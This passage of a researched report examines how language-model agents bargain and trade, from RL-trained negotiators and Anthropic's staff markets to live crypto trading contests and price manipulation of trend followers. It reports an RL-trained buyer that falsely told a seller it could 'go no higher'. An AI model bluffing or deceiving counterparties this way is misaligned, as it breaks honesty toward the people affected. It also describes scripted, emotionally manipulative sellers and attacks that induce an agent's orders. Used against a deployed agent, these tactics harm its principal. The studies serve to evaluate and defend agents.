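A forced cut is better evidence, but Tran and Yu acknowledge that a one-period test can miss an agent that punishes only large or repeated cuts. The test also requires a market that the researcher can copy. To check an agent already in use, a principal would have to simulate its market or compare cuts across similar real markets, which would give less precise results.

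## Language models bargaining with trained, scripted and stronger counterparties

An agent that sets prices can respond to a rival only with another price, while one that bargains can also argue, bluff, refuse or walk away. These options give it more ways to protect or lose its principal's money. In April 2026, a research team trained a program specifically to haggle with a language model, and the program captured most of the gains from trade.

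### A buyer trained on the money it saved

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a buyer and a seller bargain over items from Amazon, such as books, beauty products and kitchen goods. The buyer has a budget, the seller has a cost, and neither knows the other's limit. On each turn, an agent writes private reasoning, a message to the other side, and a formal move such as an offer, an acceptance or an exit.

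Both agents ran on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open-weight model, but only the buyer learned. The software blocked any offer from the seller below its cost, so the buyer could not profit from a seller that forgot its own limit. After each completed deal the buyer received a score:

$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

Here $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ is the seller's cost and $P$ is the agreed price. When the budget is above the cost, the score is the buyer's share of the surplus, which is 1 if the buyer pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it spends its whole budget. A bargain that ends without a deal also scores 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the bargain stops and the score is −1. In some bargains the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so any deal has a negative score and the buyer does best to leave.

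One test product was a beauty item with a list price of $70, and the buyer had $56 to spend. If the seller's cost was $25 (an invented figure), the two would have $31 to divide.

| Outcome | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays $56 | 0 / 31 | 0 |
| Buyer pays $40.50 | 15.5 / 31 | 0.50 |
| Buyer pays $30 | 26 / 31 | 0.84 |
| No deal | none | 0 |
| Buyer offers $60 | fixed penalty | −1 |

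Before training, the buyer opened at $50 and, when the seller asked for $60, jumped to its limit of $56. After training, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and closed the deal there. It told the seller that it could "go no higher", which was false, since its limit was $26 higher. The score doesn't penalize false statements, so an agent trained this way is likely to bluff.

The buyer improved unevenly. In the first dozen rounds of training, it learned to open lower and lower, until the seller kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers a little and reached more deals. From about the thirtieth round it lowered them again, but about 90% of bargains still ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the buyer's growing skill at persuasion. The bargains did get longer, which fits this explanation, but they would also get longer if the seller gave way to repeated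 low offers regardless of what the buyer said.

The researchers then tested the trained buyer and a range of other models on 128 new products, with four bargains for each.

| Buyer | Average score | Bargains that ended in a deal | Buyer's share of the surplus in those deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 37% |
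| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |

The untrained model scored so low partly because it offered more than its budget in a tenth of its bargains, which a spending limit enforced outside the model would have prevented. The trained buyer almost never exceeded its budget.

These figures come close to measuring exploitation directly. The trained buyer had practiced against this seller, so its strategy was tailored to it, while GPT-5.4 can stand in for a sensible buyer that has not studied the seller's habits. The two buyers reached a deal equally often, but the seller kept 56% of the surplus in its deals with GPT-5.4 and only 16% with the trained buyer. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-5.4 may be a poor bargainer.

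The trained buyer also did well against a seller it had never met, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. It took 41% of the surplus in completed deals, while a GPT-5.4 buyer took 18%. However, only 75% of the trained buyer's bargains ended in a deal, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. (The paper gives 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average score and its share in completed deals. The two can't be equal when a quarter of the bargains failed, so what follows relies on the shares.)

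These figures imply that the GPT-5.4 seller kept about $75 of every $100 of possible surplus against a copy of itself, and $44 against the trained buyer. The buyer's share rose from about $17 to $31. The remaining $16 or so of the seller's loss went to nobody, because more bargains collapsed. In the Bristol experiments, most of what people lost when trading against the GDX robots did not go to the robots either. A principal whose agent meets a hard bargainer can therefore lose about as much from failed deals as from worse terms.

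### Sellers that beg, insult and refuse

Liu and colleagues also gave the seller three hostile scripts. In one, the seller pleaded desperately for a higher price. In another, it threatened and insulted the buyer. In the third, it praised its own position and refused nearly every offer. The table shows the average scores.

| Seller | GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | Trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.402 | 0.766 |
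| Begging | 0.380 | 0.695 |
| Insulting | 0.126 | 0.499 |
| Unyielding | −0.001 | 0.117 |

The paper describes the general-purpose models as showing "artificial empathy" towards the begging seller, but their scores don't support this very well. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.02 lower against the begging seller than against the neutral one, a smaller drop than the trained buyer's.

Both buyers' shares of the surplus fell much more when the seller was insulting. In completed deals with that seller, GPT-5.4 took 14% of the surplus and the trained buyer took 50%. A seller instructed to be aggressive may also ask for more and concede less, which would lower any buyer's share, so these results don't show that the insults intimidated GPT-5.4.

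The unyielding seller is the most worrying for a principal. In the deals GPT-5.4 made with this seller, it took just 1.6% of the surplus and paid almost its whole budget, so its score of zero wasn't just the harmless result of walking away from bad offers. Writing such a script takes almost no effort and requires no knowledge of the buyer. The buyers in this experiment had only one seller to deal with, so the script would work less well in most real markets, where buyers can go elsewhere.

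*EvoEmo* (2025) takes a more elaborate approach, searching for the emotional tactics that work best. It treats a buyer's emotions as a sequence in which the current emotion determines how likely each emotion is to come next. The method tries many such sequences in negotiations between language models, then keeps and recombines the ones that produce the best results. The evolved buyers saved more money and reached agreement more often and faster than buyers with no emotional instructions or with one fixed emotion. The buyer's underlying model doesn't change, so a counterparty could use the method without training a model. Like the scripted insults, though, these results don't establish that the other side responds to emotion as a person would, because an angry message usually contains a firmer position as well.

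### One seller and several buyers

A seller can also lose money by bargaining with the wrong buyer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a July 2026 follow-up by Liu, Chen and colleagues, has one seller negotiate with several buyers in separate conversations. Each buyer has a secret budget and starts with an offer. The seller has a message limit for each buyer and a total limit that is too low to bargain fully with all of them.

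Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and it has eight messages, with at most four for any one buyer. These numbers are invented.

| Buyer | Opening offer | Secret budget | Most the seller could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Second | 45 | 100 | 60 |
| Third | 42 | 55 | 15 |

A seller that concentrates on the buyer with the highest opening offer can earn at most 20, even if it bargains perfectly. If it first sends each buyer one message to test how easily they raise their offers, it still has enough messages left to bargain with the second buyer, who could be worth three times as much.

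As sellers, leading language models, including ones that reason at length, mostly fixed on the best early bid and rarely looked for a buyer with more to spend. A seller trained with a score based on its profit learned to test the buyers, set high opening prices and close deals with the buyers who had larger budgets. It earned substantially more than the models without this training, and it kept that advantage with budgets and negotiating styles it had not met in training.

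The untrained seller's loss here is a shortfall rather than exploitation, because the wealthier buyer did nothing to cause it. But a buyer who knew that the seller gives most of its attention to the highest opening offer could open slightly above the likely competition and then barely raise its offer.

### Agents that know what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Salesforce, found that its language model agents worked out what the other side valued but failed to demand something in return for it. Misreading the opponent was not the main reason they bargained badly.

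The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery time, model, color, interior and warranty. Each agent had its own private weights for these terms. The researchers scored the final contract for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (that side's ideal contract). In some bargains, an agent's prompt also ranked the other side's priorities. Each row below covers 100 bargains between agents running on Qwen3-235B, and the scores are averages over completed deals.

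| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Bargains without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. A seller who knows that a buyer badly wants a luxury interior can offer it in exchange for a higher price, but these sellers tended to offer it without asking for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price than sellers who did not.

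The buyer's gain in the third row may be smaller than it looks. If failed bargains count as zero, the buyer's average goes from 0.57 to 0.56 when the seller learns the buyer's priorities, and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. By this measure, the information hurt the seller and didn't help the buyer. But the failure rates are noisy. Bargains with neither side informed failed 13% of the time in this experiment and only 5% of the time in another batch of 100.

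The agents' private reasoning indicates that they understood the information. About halfway through a negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's priorities was correct. Uninformed agents also did better than chance. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in repeated games and poker, where a model's internal activations contained more information about its opponent than the model used.

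Cosentino and colleagues then examined each change an agent made to its offer that it thought the other side would like. A good negotiator would usually gain something on its own priorities in the same move. These agents typically gained nothing or lost ground, and when only one side had the extra information, that side tended to get less in return for its concessions. Knowing what the other side wanted seems to have helped the agents choose what to concede.

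In 123 sales of the same model of car, the final price was closely related to the first price either side proposed, and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. This correlation does not prove that the opening offer caused the result, but it fits what happened with the trained buyer, which learned within a few rounds of training that a very low opening offer worked. It also fits the invented example of the café owner, whose agent settled halfway between the two opening offers, so the wholesaler got a higher price by starting high.

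The researchers tried a simple fix, requiring both agents to name something they would concede and something they wanted in return before each offer. The offers became tidier, but the contracts were no more efficient, and the share of bargains without a deal rose from 13% to 20% among informed agents.

Cosentino and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yuan Deng and others in which language models did take advantage of private information when bargaining only over price. The difficulty may therefore be trading one term against another over several turns. The Salesforce experiments used open-weight models, with a repeat on DeepSeek-R1, so they do not rule out that the strongest current models can make such trade-offs.

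### Patience in the prompt

Time is another source of bargaining power. In a classic model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. Each round of delay makes an agreement less valuable. If the first side values an agreement one round later at a fraction $\delta_1$ of its present value, and the second side at $\delta_2$, the side that proposes first receives a share of

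$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

With $\delta_1=0.95$ and $\delta_2=0.90$, the first side is more patient and gets 69%. If we swap the two numbers, it gets only 34%, even though it still proposes first. The impatient side accepts less because it would lose more by holding out. In the model, both sides can work out the result in advance, so they agree in the first round and lose nothing to delay.

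Agents that haggle for several rounds lose value through the delay. If each round reduces a deal's remaining value to both sides by 5%, a deal reached after eight rounds has lost about a third of its value. A principal who judged an agent only by how often it closed a deal would miss this loss. The trained buyer's score did not account for this loss, although its bargains grew longer during training.

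An agent usually learns from its prompt how urgent a deal is, so a sentence about timing could affect the outcome more than a firm might expect. If a buyer tells her agent that she needs the goods by Friday, the agent may accept a worse offer sooner, which benefits the seller even if the seller never sees the instruction. Paying for speed may be right if the deadline is real, but a buyer who mentions Friday only in passing may pay for speed she did not need.

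### Employees who let Claude sell their belongings

The studies described so far used invented budgets and principals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real owners and goods, which the company ran among its own staff in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the employees again.

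Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants knew that only one version's deals would be carried out, but not which version it was or how the versions differed. That version used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants met afterwards to exchange the goods.

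People with Opus agents completed about two more deals in the mixed markets than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item and found that Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, while Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The estimates could be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

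The price gap was much larger in a few individual sales. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. For a lab-grown ruby, a higher opening price again preceded the better result. Opus asked $60 and got $65 after several agents bid, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35.

This evidence does not show that Opus recognized Haiku agents or adapted to their habits. Opus may just bargain better with everybody. Either way, the owner of the weaker agent loses money and would benefit from a better model. Hiding which model she uses would help only if opponents were adapting to it.

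### Whether owners noticed

Anthropic asked the participants to compare the results of all four versions before revealing which models were used. People rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. People were slightly more satisfied with their Opus deals, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

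Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the goods and prices Opus obtained and 11 preferred those Haiku obtained. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

The evidence that participants didn't notice a difference between the agents is weaker than it seems. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant on the usual test. A split of 17 to 11 could occur whether many people noticed a difference or nobody did. The fairness ratings are more convincing because they are so close. It also matters that participants could compare all four results, since someone who uses an agent in an ordinary market sees only one and can't know what a better agent would have achieved.

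### Instructions against models

Some owners asked for a friendly negotiator and others for a tough one. Tough instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on how much buyers paid. Sellers who asked for tough agents got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the asking prices they had named in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. These sellers may have had better items, but the result still suggests that an owner gains more from giving an agent a good price than from telling it to be aggressive.

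One possible reason is that an asking price or a deadline affects which offers an agent should accept, while toughness may affect only how it writes. The agents did adopt the styles their owners wanted, and one negotiated throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. However, Anthropic mentions a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompts affected how well their agents did. Participants in Project Deal also chose their own instructions, so tough and friendly owners could have differed in other ways.

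Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), dealt with that problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked briefly to Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

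Both experiments tested only Anthropic's models, on its own employees. Anthropic charges more for its stronger models, so it benefits from a finding that customers should pay for a better one. The comparison between Opus and Haiku was randomized, which makes it hard to dismiss, but it did not test either model against another company's agent or a trained buyer. Anthropic also notes that its first market was not especially competitive. Colleagues trading old belongings have little reason to use an agent that insults people or refuses every offer.

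### What an agent does not know about its owner

In Project Swap, Anthropic also measured how well the agents understood the people they traded for. Each participant ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same books based on the conversation. The agent and participant preferred the same book in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27, whereas guessing would have produced 22 or 23.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. The agent was wrong about nearly two in five pairs, so it is also a poor basis for spending someone's money. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners.

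In the earlier Project Deal, for example, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard of the exact model he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly. A single question would have prevented the purchase, but the rules did not allow the agent to ask him.

A tougher negotiator would have bought the same snowboard for less. The café owner's agent, however, might haggle the wholesaler down to a very good price for beans that her customers don't like. This second kind of loss does not appear in the studies with invented budgets, because the researchers tell each agent exactly what every outcome is worth to its principal.

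## Language models trading with real money

On a live exchange, a language model agent trades mostly against professional programs. The crypto firm Arrakis (2026) classified the accounts on Trade.xyz, an exchange where several language models have traded real money. Market makers held fewer than one in 200 accounts but handled 63% of the trading volume. Other fast bots handled 6.7%, and accounts that looked like retail customers handled 16.7%.

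Several groups have tested language models in live markets since October 2025. Many of the agents lost money, and some lost more than half their capital. An agent can lose because it forecasts badly, pays too much in fees, takes positions that are too large, or trades against someone who profits from a pattern in its orders. Only the last is exploitation, and the best-documented tests did not measure it directly.

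### Six models with $10,000 each

The research company Nof1 started its Alpha Arena contest on 18 October 2025. It gave each of six models $10,000 to trade for 17 days on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Traders can use leverage, which means putting down only part of a position's value. At ten times leverage, a trader who puts down $1,000 gains or loses the same amount as someone who holds $10,000 worth of the coin.

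According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every model received the same prompt every two to three minutes, along with prices and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies. The models got no news and no record of their earlier decisions. They could bet on a rise or a fall, hold, or close a position, and each new position needed a profit target and a stop-loss. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the final results.

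| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

The ranking is based on one run per model. AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had more than $23,000 on 27 October, with Qwen close behind. DeepSeek would have narrowly won if the contest had ended that day.

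Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, a little under a quarter of its loss. Qwen paid $1,654 on only 43 trades because it took much larger positions. In Nof1's trial runs, fees had been the main cause of losses, since the models kept taking gains too small to cover them. Nof1 then introduced leverage and changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions. These changes reduced losses from fees but probably increased losses from adverse price moves.

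On 19 October, for example, Claude had about $10,260 in its account and bought bitcoin worth about $67,000. Its stop-loss was 1.5% below the current price, so a fall of that size would have cost it a tenth of its money. Bitcoin rose instead, and Claude made about $1,800.

Some bad forecasts came from the deployment interface. When early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order even though the prompts stated the order, which makes a falling price look like a rising one.

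### A second contest, on technology shares

Nof1 ran another contest, which it called Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded contracts on Trade.xyz that followed the prices of Tesla, Nvidia and other US technology shares. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes four versions of the contest: a baseline, one that required strict stop-losses, one that showed each model its rivals' account values and rankings, and one that allowed maximum leverage. Each model had $10,000 in each version, for a total of $320,000.

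Six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35% in the version that showed rivals' results, but it averaged 12% across all four versions.

Alibaba's Qwen had won the first contest with 43 trades. This time it made 1,418 trades in the version where Grok made 158. Again, each model ran once per version, and all four versions covered the same two weeks, so the four versions are not a substitute for repeated runs in different market conditions.

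### Thousands of agents with their owners' settings

DX Research Group, a company that runs trading agents for its users, has published far more detailed records. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two of its services. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded 12 newly created joke cryptocurrencies with their owners' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16% of accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value.

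Fees could explain a good part of those losses. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would lose half its money even if prices never moved. Professional bots can't have caused the losses, because only the agents could trade in this market.

The company had tried to make the agents aware of this cost. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that moving one sentence about the fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of agents' explanations that mentioned the fee from 3% to 74%. In some tests, the agents then became too reluctant to trade.

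The company's later service, DXAP, let users set up agents to trade perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's live prices. Barton and colleagues studied it from 8 June to 15 August 2026, when about 100 agents were active at a time. Most accounts held $10,000 of pretend money, and only six users traded with real money, in positions of at most $2,000.

In the last four days of the study, DXAP agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of Hyperliquid's retail traders. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only 353 trades by agents, and trades on the same day tend to win or lose together. Barton and colleagues found that ignoring this clustering makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the agents' underlying rate could be from about 28% to 54%. The share of winning trades is also a poor guide to profit.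 Qwen won the first Alpha Arena contest although at most 30% of its trades made money.

The evidence that the DXAP agents lost money overall is stronger. Between 8 June and 26 July they lost $217,000 at a uniform fee rate, and they would have lost $148,000 without fees. Barton and colleagues found no source of information that helped the agents predict prices better than chance.

Leverage caused much of the agents' losses. When losses use up nearly all of the deposit behind a position, the exchange liquidates the position, or closes it. Only 3% of the agents' positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing positions.

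An agent's leverage depended mainly on its owner's settings. Owners set five sliders from 1 to 5, and each step on the risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4. If the owner's written instructions gave a leverage figure, the agent usually stayed close to it. Agents did not adjust their leverage to market volatility on their own. Median leverage was 5x both in the calmest markets and in markets almost six times as volatile, where liquidations were six times as common.

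Of the 205 liquidations, 128 involved agents that followed recent price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum, though these agents held only 11% of all positions. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations. The slider may not be the whole cause, since owners who chose the maximum could also have written more aggressive instructions.

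### Gains the agents did not keep

About 43% of DXAP positions showed a gain of at least 3% at some point within 24 hours. Almost half of these positions closed at a loss, and only 13% kept at least half of their best gain.

These figures probably exaggerate what the agents missed. Nobody knows in advance when a price will peak, and even a random series of prices has a high point. The typical position also lasted only about two hours, so some of the gains may have appeared after the agent had sold.

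A fairer comparison is with a simple rule that closes every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This rule would have improved the agents' results by an average of 0.39% per position, mostly by avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tested would have made the agents profitable, because better exits would not have made up for poor choices of what to buy.

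The agents with pretend accounts still lost heavily, even though their orders never reached the exchange and so no counterparty could see or use a pattern in them. Losses like those in Alpha Arena can therefore happen without an opponent who understands the models.

A better model might not have helped either. In June 2026 the company replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Running Claude Fable 5 through them cost $204, compared with $8 for Qwen3.7-plus. The stronger model did get better prices in Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, but being good at bargaining with another agent evidently does not mean a model can predict a coin's price well.

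### Currency trading in Hong Kong

The University of Hong Kong's test, Agentic Trader, began in April 2026. Ten models from US and Chinese companies each started with $100,000 and traded major currencies, precious metals and a US share index. The researchers gave them the same tools, leverage settings and live market data, but no strategy. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes the test as live trading but does not specify whether the capital was real.

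After six weeks, returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 took small positions and roughly broke even, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the larger losses. The announcement is inconsistent about the winner, because it also states that Kimi K2.5 had the strongest return.

DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, while the three most profitable models made between 500 and 800. Grok made only about 200. DeepSeek and Gemini also used relatively high leverage and had larger falls in account value during the run. Overtrading and leverage are plausible causes of DeepSeek's loss, but the published results don't separate their effects from those of bad forecasts or report each model's trading costs. Each model had only one six-week run, so luck could also explain much of the ranking.

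### What order records could show

Profit and loss alone can't show whether a model was exploited. Every perpetual futures contract has a trader on each side, so apart from fees, each dollar the Alpha Arena models lost went to another trader, but that trader may have known nothing about the models. A profitable agent can also be exploited. If someone was trading ahead of Qwen, for example, it might otherwise have earned more than $2,232.

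Prices just before and after an agent's trades would be more informative. The table gives invented average prices for an agent that always buys at 100.

| What is happening | One minute before | At the purchase | One minute after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot predict prices | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| A bot buys ahead of the agent and sells to it | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| A faster trader sells to the agent's old bid after bad news | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
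| The agent buys whatever has just risen | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

These patterns can look alike. Prices rose by an average of 1.4% in the four hours before DXAP agents entered positions and fell by 0.07% in the four hours after, though the fall could be chance. On a real account, this might suggest that a bot was trading ahead, but no one else could see most of these orders.

A principal could learn more by delaying a random half of the agent's orders by 30 seconds. If the price still rises at the originally planned time, the agent is probably following the market. If the rise is also delayed by 30 seconds, somebody may be reacting to the order.

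A researcher could also use Hyperliquid's public records to check whether the same accounts repeatedly bought just before the agent and sold just afterwards. To estimate the fitted gain, the researcher would compare those accounts' profits around the agent's trades with their profits around similar traders' trades.

### Bots that trade ahead

Front-running bots, which place their own orders ahead of a trade they expect, are common on blockchains. Ma, Jiang and colleagues put the losses from such attacks at several billion dollars in *Surviving in Dark Forest*. No known documented case on a crypto exchange or prediction market involves a victim identifiable as a language model agent. This is weak evidence that such agents haven't been front-run, because a bot can profit from a visible order without its owner ever learning who placed it.

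Nof1 gave potential opponents in Alpha Arena unusually good information by publishing the models' prompts, which listed open positions and their stop-loss prices. But to trigger Claude's stop-loss, an attacker would have had to push bitcoin down by 1.5%, and doing so would have cost far more than the attacker could have made from a $67,000 position. Large orders in thinly traded assets are more attractive targets. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) tests this danger for options, using an attacker that induces an agent to place an order and then trades against it.

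An opponent could also try to predict which asset an agent will choose. DXAP showed its agents a list of nine coins, including the three with the largest recent gains. Agents chose listed coins in 46.5% of their trades, about five times as often as expected by chance. They picked the third-largest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was unlisted. A trader who could see the same ranking could buy a coin just before it entered the top three.

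Predicting the exact trade would be harder. When researchers gave models the same situation three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90% or more. This inconsistency is inconvenient for a principal who wants a reliable agent, but it leaves an opponent with fewer patterns to exploit.

### Why professional firms still rely on people

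Professional firms had adopted language models widely by 2026, but mostly for work other than deciding trades. According to ThinkAdvisor, firms used them to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, and kept people involved whenever real money was at stake. In November 2026, Sina reported that brokers and asset managers in China used language models for research and left trading decisions to quantitative systems and human review.

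Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that models can find relevant information but do not weight it correctly. They also time trades badly, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often. Models given identical instructions behave very differently, so a firm has to learn each model's tendencies.

Firms also can't easily test these agents on past prices. As ThinkAdvisor points out, a current model trading as if it were March 2020 has already learned how that month turned out. Live contests avoid this problem, but most have been short. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found that the median model made a profit in only two.

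Some retail brokers have been less cautious. According to harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, Robinhood and others now let customers trade through AI agents.

Public evidence may understate what professionals are doing. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, found no lasting advantage in any of the public projects he had followed. But he expects anyone who develops a successful agent to keep it secret, since publicity would be worth less than the trading profits.

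## Manipulation and crowding when many delegated traders react alike

Moving the price of bitcoin just to trigger Claude's stop-loss in Alpha Arena would have been unprofitable. But if thousands of agents respond to a price move in the same way, an opponent can profit from triggering them all. Agents that all sell on the same signal can also hurt one another without any opponent. In both cases, each agent may be following a rule that would serve its principal well if few others used it.

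Almost all the evidence on these dangers comes from simulations, and most of the simulated traders are not language models.

### Buying so that others will follow

Economists have long studied speculators who start a price trend so they can sell to the people who follow it. In *A Model of Financial Market Control* (2022), the followers buy today whenever the price rose yesterday, a deliberately crude rule that goes back to a 1990 paper by De Long and others.

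Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether algorithms would discover this scheme. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026) summarizes the results. In their simulated market, a few speculators have information about changes in an asset's value. After good news, they buy until the price is well above the new value. Trend followers buy too, and the speculators then sell as the price falls back to that value. After bad news, they can do the reverse.

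In the invented example below, good news raises the value of a share from 100 to 101. Every 100 shares of net buying raise the price by 1, and everyone who trades on a given day gets that day's price. The trend followers buy 100 shares today for each 1 that the price rose yesterday.

| Day | Speculators | Trend followers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 200 | Do nothing | 102 |
| 2 | Hold | Buy 200 | 104 |
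| 3 | Sell 200 | Buy 200 | 104 |
| 4 | Do nothing | Do nothing | 101, once everyone has the news |

The speculators made 400 even though they paid more than the shares were worth. The followers lost 1,200, because they hold 400 shares that cost 104 each and are worth 101. The other 800 of that loss went to whoever sold shares at 102 and 104 on the first two days, such as market makers, who didn't need a plan to profit.

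The scheme fails if the followers react less strongly to price rises. If they had bought half as many shares each time the price rose by 1, the speculators would have had to sell at 101.50 and would have lost 100. The scheme also fails if someone bets against the rise. An arbitrageur who sold 200 borrowed shares on day 2 would have held the price at 102, so the followers would have stopped buying and the speculators would have lost 400.

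In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), informed speculators can create a bubble together only if trend following is strong and arbitrageurs face limits on how much they can trade. The speculators must also be few, because they have to coordinate. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each of them is tempted to sell before the others. It is also hard to punish a speculator who never joined the buying, because without a bubble he has little to lose. The simulated speculators overcame both problems without communicating, by using rules triggered by price movements.

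This is exploitation as defined here, but it targets a crowd. If the followers in the example were 400 clients with one share each, any one of them could have stayed out and saved 3 without changing the result for the others.

### Planners on one side, possibly language models on the other

The speculators are optimizing algorithms, not language models. Goldstein calls their method "coupled Q-learning" or "AI planning". These programs have more structure than ordinary Q-learners, which helps them predict how the market will develop and plan for it.

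The planning seems to matter, because ordinary Q-learners in the same market did not produce this pattern. In an earlier paper by the same team, the Q-learners learned only to trade less aggressively against one another. When random trading was heavy, they did so because a few bad outcomes had led them to avoid large orders, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Much the same happened to the Q-learning traders in Tran and Yu's market.

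A program can also learn to manipulate prices without Q-learning. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the strategies that earn most. Its trader pushed up the price by buying heavily, then sold at higher prices to other simulated traders who expected the rise to continue. When its trades could not move the price, as in a test on historical data, it mostly bought cheap shares. A firm that trains an agent only on past prices is therefore unlikely to teach it manipulation by accident.

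Goldstein argues that experiments with algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments with people, since being in a laboratory doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. This is only partly convincing because, even if the algorithm is the same, the result depends on how strongly the followers react and how little the arbitrageurs can do, both of which the researchers chose.

No known experiment has put language model traders in the followers' role, but several findings suggest that some would fit it. The agents in Ouyang and Sui's share markets traded on recent price rises, and they gave momentum more weight relative to news in their written reasoning while shares were overpriced. The bubble may partly explain this shift, since prices have usually been rising by then. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and others in which language models'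 forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as people's. The DXAP agents also entered positions, on average, after prices had risen.

But the tendency to follow trends varies a lot between models, and speculators would have little to exploit in a crowd of agents that price shares as accurately as DeepSeek V3 did. Such manipulation becomes more plausible if most agents run on a model that follows trends, or if their owners tell them to.

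### Trend followers and "manipulators" in crypto markets

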